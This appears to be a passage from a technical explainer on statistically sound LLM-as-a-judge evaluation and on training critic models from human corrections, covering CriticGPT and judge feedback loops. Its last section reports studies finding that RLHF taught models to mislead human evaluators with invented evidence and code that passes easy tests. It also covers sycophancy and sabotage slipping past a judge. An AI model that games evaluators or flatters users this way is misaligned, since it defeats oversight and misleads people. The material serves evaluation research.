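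With 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled clean outputs, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points. After the small-sample adjustments, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 4.5%. If reviewers had ignored the judge and labelled 500 random outputs, the margin would have been about 1.2 points. Finding 100 failures by random sampling would have required reading about 5,000 outputs.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from specificity. An error of one point in specificity changes the estimate by about 1.2 points, and with 400 clean outputs the evaluators can measure specificity only to within about two points. Having the judge score more outputs wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Even the best split of the 500 labels, 16 failures and 484 clean outputs, would reduce the margin only to 2.5 points. To match the precision of 500 random labels, the evaluators would need about 2,500 clean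 outputs in addition to their 100 failures.

In the paper's simulations, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while an interval calculated from uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. In tests on votes for the better of two chatbot answers, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

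### When the judge saves human labels

A judge helps most in estimating the failure rate when that rate is near 50% and the judge makes few errors. Estimates from human labels alone are least precise near 50%, so the judge's scores can improve them more. When failures are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when a judge reduces the number of human labels needed, assuming that it can score unlimited outputs and that evaluators draw their labelled sample at random. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for it to save any labels. At 90%, it saves labels only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, only if the rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a 2% failure rate, the judge would need about 98% on both, and the example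 judge, whose sensitivity is 85%, would need a specificity of nearly 99%.

Current judges are often too inaccurate to reduce the number of human labels needed, even on tasks where failures are common. In the chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* made the same comparison for models checking one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

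These counts favor the judges because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure error rates. They also show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many human labels it saves. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample directly. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a judge could score well by accepting nearly everything. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 checked answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and reduced the number of human labels by about 30%.

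### Showing that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes evaluators only need to show that a failure rate is below some limit, perhaps before a release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags. For a 3% limit, a model failing exactly 3% of the time would have a flag rate of 0.85 × 3% + 0.05 × 97%, or 7.4%. The observed flag rate of 6.6% is lower, but evaluators have to allow for chance and for errors in the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity.

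With 100 labelled failures, 400 clean outputs and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, a model passes only if its flag rate is below about 5.6%. The example model therefore fails, although its true failure rate is 2%. If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would rise to about 7.0% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

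With these labels, the evaluators could show only that the failure rate is below about 4.3%. With ten failures in 500 random labels, they could show that it is below about 3.4%. Feng and colleagues found that their test could outperform human labels alone if the judge was good enough. They acknowledge that it is less likely to recognise a safe model than methods based on prediction-powered inference, but argue that it is worth using because evaluators can see which of the judge's errors is causing the problem.

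### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It relies on a simple identity:

failure rate = flag rate + (failure rate − flag rate)

The evaluators know the flag rate for all 10,000 outputs. They estimate the part in brackets from a random sample that people have labelled.

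Suppose reviewers label 1,160 random outputs, the same number as 660 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs combined. On average, this sample contains about 23 failures and 77 flags, so its failure rate is 4.6 points lower than its flag rate. Subtracting this difference from the 6.6% flag rate gives an estimate of 6.6% − 4.6% = 2.0%.

The plain form of prediction-powered inference is correct on average, but it is less precise than ignoring the judge. Its margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 when using the 1,160 human labels alone. The margin is wider because the plain form requires estimating how often the judge misses a failure or raises a false alarm, which happens on 5.2% of outputs. Using the human labels alone requires estimating only the failure rate, which is 2%.

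The tuned form, known as PPI++, relies on the judge only as much as the judge deserves:

estimate = failure rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in all outputs − flag rate in sample)

The estimate ignores the judge when λ is 0 and takes the plain form when λ is 1. Suppose the sample contains 90 flags and 28 failures. Its flag rate of 7.8% is too high, so it probably contains too many failures as well. With λ at 0.25, the estimate falls from 2.4% to 2.1%.

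The best λ is the covariance between failures and flags divided by the variance of the flags. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. In the example, that is 25.8% − 0.3%, or about 0.25. The plain form improves on human labels alone only if this difference is greater than 0.5, so it is always worse than human labels alone when the judge's precision is below 50%.

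With the best λ, the margin falls from about 0.8 points to 0.7. Tuning λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.20, so using the judge reduces the variance as much as adding about 300 human labels, or about 25 hours of reading.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this kind of correction only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The example judge is just above 0.2, but its scores contain more information than its flags. If the evaluators used the failure rate for each score in the earlier table instead of a yes-or-no verdict, ρ² would rise to 0.39 and the margin would fall to about 0.63 points.

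Estimating λ from a small sample adds error. To limit this, Arawjo pulls the estimated λ towards a more stable value and requires at least 15 human labels, but 15 is far too few when failures are rare.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in exchange for stability. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allow the error rates to vary only within a range that the human labels suggest. The range is a 75% credible interval, so it will sometimes exclude the true value, which introduces the bias. Their method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimated the judge's error rates separately at different levels of confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both maximum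 reductions came when human labels were scarce.

### Reviewing every flag and a sample of the rest

The evaluators can do much better with the same 1,160 labels if they stop sampling completely at random. They can review all 660 flagged outputs and a random 500 of the others. The first part has no sampling error, so the only uncertainty is how many failures the judge missed:

estimated failures = confirmed flags + (9,340 / 500) × failures found in the unflagged sample

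Each failure in the sample stands for about 19 in the whole unflagged group. The margin is about 0.46 points.

| How evaluators use the human labels | Approximate margin |
|---|---|
| 1,160 random outputs, with the Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.7 points |
| 1,160 random outputs, with plain prediction-powered inference | 1.3 points |
| 1,160 random outputs, ignoring the judge | 0.8 points |
| 1,160 random outputs, with tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.7 points |
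| All 660 flags and 500 random unflagged outputs | 0.46 points |

The judge is more useful here for choosing which outputs people read than for correcting the failure count afterwards. Reviewers also read every flagged output, so the same review shows which of those outputs are failures.

However, 0.46 is an average margin based on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when reviewers expect to find only one or two failures. If they find none, the usual formula gives 1.7% with a margin of zero, which excludes the true rate. If they find one, the lower end of the interval is 1.5%, although they have already confirmed failures in 1.7% of the outputs. An *exact interval* avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly:

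| Failures found in 500 unflagged outputs | Chance of this result | Estimated failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1.7% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.9% | 1.7% to 2.7% |
| 2 | 27% | 2.1% | 1.7% to 3.0% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.3% | 1.8% to 3.3% |

The exact intervals are lopsided because there could be many more misses than the sample suggests, but not many fewer. The upper limit in the first row allows for 69 misses instead of the 56 calculated earlier, because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% risk at each end.

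Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. If all 500 labels are "clean", every resample will be clean too, and the interval will again have zero width. Arawjo's simulations led to a general warning against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, but rare failures cause this problem in much larger samples too.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in the unflagged sample. A reviewer who wrongly fails 3% of clean outputs would report about 15 false failures there, and each would add about 19 failures to the estimate. At least one other reviewer should therefore check every failure reported in this sample.

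### How many reviews, and where to spend them

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a way to plan the number of reviews in advance. The evaluators first work out how many random human labels they would need without a judge, *n\**. If the judge scores *N* outputs, the number of human reviews needed for the same precision is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

If the evaluators want a margin of 0.5 points at a failure rate of 2%, they would need about 3,010 labels without a judge. Using the example judge's flags on 10,000 outputs would reduce that to about 2,560, and using its scores would reduce it to about 2,080. Running the judge on more outputs reduces the number further, but never below (1 − ρ²) × *n\**, which is about 2,400 with the flags, and only a better judge would lower that limit.

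The evaluators have to estimate ρ² from earlier data or a pilot study. If they plan for 0.39 and the true value is 0.20, they will collect 2,080 labels and get a margin of 0.55 points instead of the planned 0.5. A small pilot could easily be this far off because it would contain only a few failures.

Kim also shows how to divide reviews between groups in which the judge is more or less reliable. The method uses a *doubly robust estimator*. It starts with a predicted human label for every output, then adds the prediction errors found in the reviewed outputs, each divided by the output's chance of selection. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right, and the evaluators know the selection chances because they set them. The previous design is a simple case in which the selection chance is 1 for each flagged output and 500 in 9,340 for each unflagged output.

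In Kim's example, a judge scores two groups of 500 outputs, with ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Evaluators can match the precision of 200 random labels with 94 human reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Another valid design, with 150 and 45, takes more than twice as many. But the reduction in reviews compared with sampling both groups at the same rate is modest. It reached 12.9% when the groups' ρ² values were 0.8 and 0.1, and was barely over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

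Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in every group. They vary more among flagged outputs, because about a quarter of those are failures, while almost no unflagged outputs are. *Neyman allocation*, a standard rule, accounts for this by assigning reviews to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Of 1,160 reviews, it assigns about 410 to flagged outputs and 750 to unflagged ones. Adjusted for the share of each group that people read, the margin of error is about 0.40 points, compared with 0.45 when they review every flagged output. This gain probably isn't worth leaving 250 flagged outputs unread, unless the evaluators care only about the failure rate.

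Dividing the unflagged outputs by score is more useful. In the earlier score table, the 800 outputs that scored 4 contain 24 of the 30 misses. If the evaluators took about 190 of their 500 unflagged reviews from this group and 310 from the 8,540 lower-scoring outputs, the margin would fall from 0.46 points to about 0.32. But this calculation assumes that the lower-scoring outputs contain almost no failures. If reviewers found none in the 310 they checked, the rule of three would still allow up to about 80 misses among all 8,540. The design gives a better estimate on average, but it offers less protection when the judge gives many failures very low scores.

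The judge's confidence can be badly calibrated and still be useful for dividing outputs into groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this by grouping GPT-5.5's benchmark answers by the model's own stated confidence, then simulating audits with 200 human labels. When each group got labels in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary random sample without grouping. When every group got the same number of labels, the error rose to 4.56 points, much worse than without grouping, because most of the answers were in one group, which got too few labels.

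### When the calibration data come from a different population

So far, the human labels and the judge's scores have come from the same batch of outputs. Evaluators would like to reuse old labels for a new batch or a new model, and researchers disagree about which methods allow this.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the failure rate doubles to 4% but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flag rate rises to 8.2%, and the correction gives (0.082 − 0.05)/0.80, which is 4%. Plain prediction-powered inference with the old labels would subtract the old difference of 4.6 points and give 3.6%. The tuned form would give only 2.4%, because it treats most of the rise in flags as noise. An estimate based on the old precision would also give 2.4%. In the paper's simulations, only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained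 unbiased when the true rate changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, questions whether the judge's error rates really stay the same, particularly when the labels come from one model and the outputs from another. If they change, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the failure rate is wrong by

[r × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − r) × (change in specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

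The denominator, which uses the old error rates, is *Youden's J*, a measure of how well the judge separates failures from clean outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a worse judge magnifies the error more. The example judge has a J of 0.80. If its specificity is 95% on one model's outputs and 94% on another's, and both models fail 2% of the time, the second model will appear to fail 3.2% of the time. A ten-point fall in sensitivity would change the estimate by only a quarter of a point.

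Fiedler tested this on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

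| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's estimated lead in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with labels from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with labels from each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels from each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

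Using Qwen's labels for both models made Gemma's small lead look like a large, certain deficit. Collecting labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that the Rogan-Gladen interval became useless. The tuned form correctly put Gemma ahead because it relies mostly on human labels when the judge is weak. It still overestimated the lead. The sample of human labels may have been unrepresentative, since a different judge gave a similar estimate with the same labels.

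Fiedler suggests measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing labels is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. But the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

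Fiedler's judges were weaker than many in use today, partly because they couldn't see the final answers, and results from four subjects with two models can't show how often a judge's error rates change this much. The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because Fiedler doesn't dispute that the Rogan-Gladen correction is right if the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler also proves that prediction-powered inference becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction if evaluators reuse labels across models and set λ to 1/J, the value needed to avoid bias, so changing the formula doesn't remove the need to assume stable error rates.

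For rare failures, the assumption that the judge's error rates haven't changed is hard to defend without new labels. A one-point change in specificity is enough to seriously distort the result, and evaluators would need thousands of clean outputs from the new model to detect it. They would do better to use those labels to estimate the failure rate directly, by reviewing the new batch's flagged outputs and a random sample of its unflagged ones. This method requires no assumption about the judge's error rates, so if the judge gets worse, the interval widens but the estimate remains unbiased.

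### What to report

Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores, even if the judge agrees closely with people. In one of the paper's demonstrations, scores from a judge with "substantial agreement" showed a highly significant difference where none existed. A report should therefore state whether its failure rate is a flag rate, a count of confirmed flags or an estimate for all outputs, and name any correction method used.

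Readers also need to know how many outputs the judge scored and flagged, how many flagged and unflagged outputs people read, how the evaluators chose those outputs, and how many failures people found in each group. With this information, readers can recalculate the estimate or apply a different method. If the estimate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the report should give both with intervals and say which model's outputs the evaluators used to measure them.

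Fiedler recommends stating which sources of uncertainty an interval covers, such as the choice of outputs or human labels, or variation between runs of the judge. Anyone who compares two models should also report the difference in J with its own interval, and justify any use of shared labels. If J is low or differs a lot between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method that gives the most convenient answer.

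For the example pipeline, a good summary might be: "The judge flagged 660 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read all 660 and confirmed 170 failures. They also read a random sample of 500 of the 9,340 unflagged outputs and found 2 failures. We estimate that 2.1% of outputs are failures (exact 95% interval 1.7% to 3.0%) and that the judge caught 82% of them (56% to 97%). The intervals account for uncertainty from sampling the unflagged outputs, but not for reviewers' mistakes."

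## Training the critic on human corrections

When reviewers check flagged outputs, they record verdicts, strike out comments and rewrite critiques. Developers can use these corrections to improve the critic. In the example pipeline, reviewers spend about 41 of their 55 hours on the 490 false alarms. If training on corrections raised specificity from 95% to 97.5%, it would halve the false alarms and save about 20 hours of review per batch.

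The critic's mistakes can remain in the corrections that developers use to fix it, because the critic helped to produce those corrections. Its flags determined which outputs people read, and people wrote the corrections by editing its critiques.

### Ways to use a correction

Suppose a reviewer edits the critique of the Nevada conversation so that it cites the message where the target helps plan the trip. Developers can use that edit in several ways.

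The simplest way to use human corrections is to revise the critic's rubric, for example by adding a rule that helping with a risky plan counts as sycophancy when the user has described warning signs. Other people can read the rule, argue with it and delete it, but a rubric can include only what someone manages to put into words.

Developers can also put the corrected critique in the prompt as an example, or store it in a memory that the critic searches when it reviews a similar output. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback used in this way from feedback that changes a model's weights. Developers can easily remove an example from a prompt, but until they do, a bad one can spread its mistake to later cases, and an old one can mislead the critic after conditions have changed.

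In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers change the critic's weights so that it is more likely to write the corrected critique when given the output. The critic learns from the whole text, including sentences that the reviewer left in without checking. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) instead uses soft prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of numbers that accompanies the prompt.

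*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) doesn't need a perfect critique to copy. Reviewers compare several critiques of the same output, or developers assume that the corrected critique is better than the original. They then train a *reward model* to predict these preferences. In the usual form, the reward model gives each critique a score, *r*, and predicts

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

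If critique A scores one point more than critique B, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a reviewer prefers A. The critic then writes many critiques, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. If reviewers are biased toward a certain style, the reward model learns that bias too, and training rewards the critic for exploiting it.

*RefCritic* (2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for training critics of mathematical solutions. Fine-tuning improved the critiques but did not make them thorough. Reinforcement learning improved them further by rewarding both correct verdicts and critiques that led to better revisions.

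### CriticGPT

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Most of the training data came from bugs that people had planted:

1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
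2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed serious problems, nitpicked or invented a problem, and on its overall quality.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

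The contractors mostly rated critiques instead of correcting them, and the planted bug gave them a known answer to check against. They agreed with each other much more often when they had a description of a bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to the noisier ratings.

On planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs that a person had already spotted, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by an unassisted person 60% of the time.

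CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than unassisted contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some didn't know the software libraries involved. They estimate that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to detect planted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

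However, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to invent one. To control this trade-off, OpenAI added a search step that generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false claims. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and invented fewer bugs than it did, though still more than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing this would have required collecting a separate set of training data at each setting.

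CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT probably found real faults, but this comparison doesn't fairly measure how many, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some contractors to mark down good answers.

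In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't help them significantly. OpenAI didn't test whether using CriticGPT in training produced a better model. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a critic can introduce new, consistent biases into the labels. The models are now far out of date, but planting faults with known answers is still a relevant method.

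### Later critics and judges

A judge trained only to pick the answer that people preferred can pick it for a bad reason, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also rewarded judges for making the same core arguments as the human critique. In tests with two small models, this consistently beat rewarding the verdict alone. The improvement held steady from about training step 70 to the end of the run.

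Human critiques are expensive, so *EnGRICH* (2026) turns them into reusable criteria and applies these to comparisons for which people recorded only a verdict. It reports consistent improvements on seven benchmarks. However, GPT-5.5 evaluated critique quality, so the evidence on critique quality reflects that model's standards.

Other researchers try to do without human critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic according to whether its critique leads to a better revised answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic in two stages, first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give helpful feedback. Checking whether a revision is better is easy on an arithmetic problem. For a fault such as sycophancy, a person or another model has to judge the revision, and any bias in that judgement enters the critic's training.

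Evidence from ordinary use is rarer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a company system in which audits led to changes in the human labels, the review process and the judge's prompts. Over one continuous period, both the reviewers and the judge came closer to the audit's verdicts. The data cover one agent in one locale, with no control group, so they can't show what caused the improvement. They do show that human reviewers and a judge can improve together when a separate audit checks both.

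### When unread outputs count as clean

Suppose a batch contains 100 flattery failures and 100 hidden sabotage failures. The judge flags 90 of the flattery failures and 30 of the sabotage failures. Reviewers confirm all 120, and nobody reads the unflagged outputs.

Developers then train a new judge on the whole batch, counting every unflagged output as clean. If the new judge can recognise each kind of failure but can't distinguish the examples the old judge caught from those it missed, it learns to score flattery 0.9 and sabotage 0.3, because 90% of the flattery and 30% of the sabotage were labelled as failures. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100 flattery failures and none of the sabotage.

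The judge's true sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the review queue no longer contains any sabotage. Reviewers would confirm every flattery flag, so the judge would look perfect to anyone who measured it on flagged outputs alone (the verification bias described in the previous section). After another round of the same training, its score for sabotage would fall from 0.3 to zero.

Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged outputs fixes this. On average, reviewers would find one of the 10 missed flattery failures and seven of the 70 missed sabotage failures. Developers leave out the unflagged outputs that nobody read and count each randomly sampled output ten times. The training data then represent 100 flattery failures and 100 sabotage failures, all correctly labeled, and the new judge scores both kinds 1.

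The weights matter more when clean outputs resemble failures. Suppose 500 outputs look like sabotage but 400 of them are clean, so the true failure rate in this group is 20%. The old judge flagged 20 of the 400 clean outputs.

| Training data | Apparent failure rate among outputs that look like sabotage |
|---|---|
| Flagged outputs only | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Flagged outputs and a random tenth of the rest, unweighted | 37 of 95 (39%) |
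| The same outputs, with the random tenth counted ten times | 100 of 500 (20%) |

In the example pipeline, reading a random tenth of the unflagged outputs (934 outputs) would take about 78 hours, which is longer than the whole flagged queue takes. The sample would contain about three of the 30 misses on average, and about 4% of such samples would contain none. Each sampled output also stands for ten, so a reviewer's mistake on one counts ten times.

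Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a similar loop can run away completely. In their model, one police officer covers two areas, and an urn contains a coloured ball for each crime on record. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When an area has *n* balls and a crime rate of λ, the chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

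n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B. With equal numbers of balls, the next ball added belongs to B 52% of the time. Each extra ball for B makes a visit there more likely, and more visits produce more recorded crimes. In the long run, the officer goes only to B. If the two rates are equal, the officer's time settles at a random split that depends on the initial records, so the records never show that the rates are equal.

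The fix is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The two areas then contribute in proportion to their real crime rates. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the chance of a visit has the same effect, and is the method used above for the random tenth.

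In simulations based on drug use in Oakland, the correct share of patrols for the busier of two districts was 56.7%. The uncorrected urn model sent all patrols there, while the repaired one settled near the correct share. Residents' reports, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't remove it. User complaints could similarly reduce a judge's error, but probably wouldn't remove it either.

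The problem is worse for a judge with a fixed threshold than for the officer, who at first has some chance of visiting either area. Outputs below the threshold have no chance of review, and reweighting can't correct for this because those outputs have no labels. The random sample gives every output some chance of review.

For judges, this loop is still inferred from how the labels arise and has not been shown experimentally. CriticGPT provides some evidence that gaps in the training data carry over to the critic. After reinforcement learning, it left out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

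### Corrections that start from the critic's draft

Suppose a set of outputs contains 100 flaws. A critic finds 70 of them and reports another 20 that don't exist. Reviewers remove 14 of the false reports and add 9 of the 30 flaws the critic missed. The corrected critiques contain 79 real flaws and 6 false reports.

Suppose developers train a new critic that reproduces these corrections perfectly. Its sensitivity and precision, measured against the corrected critiques, are both 100%, but it misses 21 flaws, and 6 of its 85 claims are false. Training on the corrections was still worthwhile, because the old critic missed 30 flaws and made 20 false claims, but the perfect score does not mean there is nothing left to find.

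Whether another round helps depends on why the reviewers missed the remaining flaws. If they ran out of time or attention, and every remaining flaw has a 30% chance of being noticed in each round, the critic keeps improving. If they could recognise only 12 of the 30 missed flaws and noticed 9 of those, they would notice about two more in the next round, and the other 18 would remain after any number of rounds.

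| | Flaws missed if reviewers notice 30% of the remainder each round | Flaws missed if reviewers can recognise only 12 of the original 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original critic | 30 | 30 |
| After one round | 21 | 21 |
| After two rounds | 15 | 19 |
| After three rounds | 10 | 18 |
| After four rounds | 7 | 18 |

The first round looks the same in both cases, and reviewers make fewer and fewer corrections in later rounds of both, so a low correction rate doesn't show that the critic is nearly complete. Reviewers will also make fewer corrections if they are tired or have come to trust the critic. These figures optimistically assume that the critic learns every correction and applies it equally well to new outputs.

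Experiments have tested parts of this loop. The anchoring studies described earlier show that people move towards a model's suggestions. In the CriticGPT study, contractors who started from the model's critique kept or deleted its comments more often than they edited them or added their own. This fits the finding that people reduced the number of problems CriticGPT invented but didn't make its critiques more thorough. But in the business study, people working with the judge improved on the judge alone mainly in sensitivity, so reviewers do sometimes add what a model missed.

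The effect of retraining on such corrections over several rounds is less certain. Dietz argues that errors compound when developers use anchored judgements to train or calibrate a judge, but didn't test this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also warns that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the human evaluators' biases and inconsistencies.

New information can restart progress after it stalls. Developers can bring in a reviewer with different expertise, have some people write critiques before seeing the critic's, or plant known flaws. OpenAI twice updated the critic that contractors used while planting bugs, so later bugs had to get past a stronger critic. Planted bugs are biased toward what contractors think of planting. In the CriticGPT study, they were also more severe and harder for people to find than natural bugs.

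### Learning what persuades reviewers

Reviewers reward critiques that seem right. If they reward convincing mistakes as much as correct criticism, training can make a critic more convincing without making it more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models that answer questions and write programs. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests people wrote when checking code.

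Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The researchers also measured how often people accepted a wrong output, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
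|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of those tests but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

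By a rough calculation, such a shift would reward a critic for inventing faults. Suppose the critic earns 1 point when a reviewer accepts a comment and loses 1 when the reviewer rejects it. An invented fault loses 0.18 points on average if reviewers accept it 41% of the time, but earns 0.30 points if they accept it 65% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good. The model saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

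Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, showed both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they hid most of the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing evidence therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but doesn't by itself explain why the original model became less accurate.

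This is a strong objection to using Wen and colleagues' numbers as an estimate for ordinary training, but it doesn't show that the evaluators weren't misled. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three set-ups. They report that Wen defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen whole stories either. But those judges had other help, such as verified quotations.

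Neither side disputes that optimising for approval can reward misleading answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that mislead while being literally true. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how GPT-4o became so sycophantic after an April 2025 update that it endorsed a user's claim to be God. Chandna and colleagues attribute such cases in released products to training on feedback from users, who have different incentives from paid annotators.

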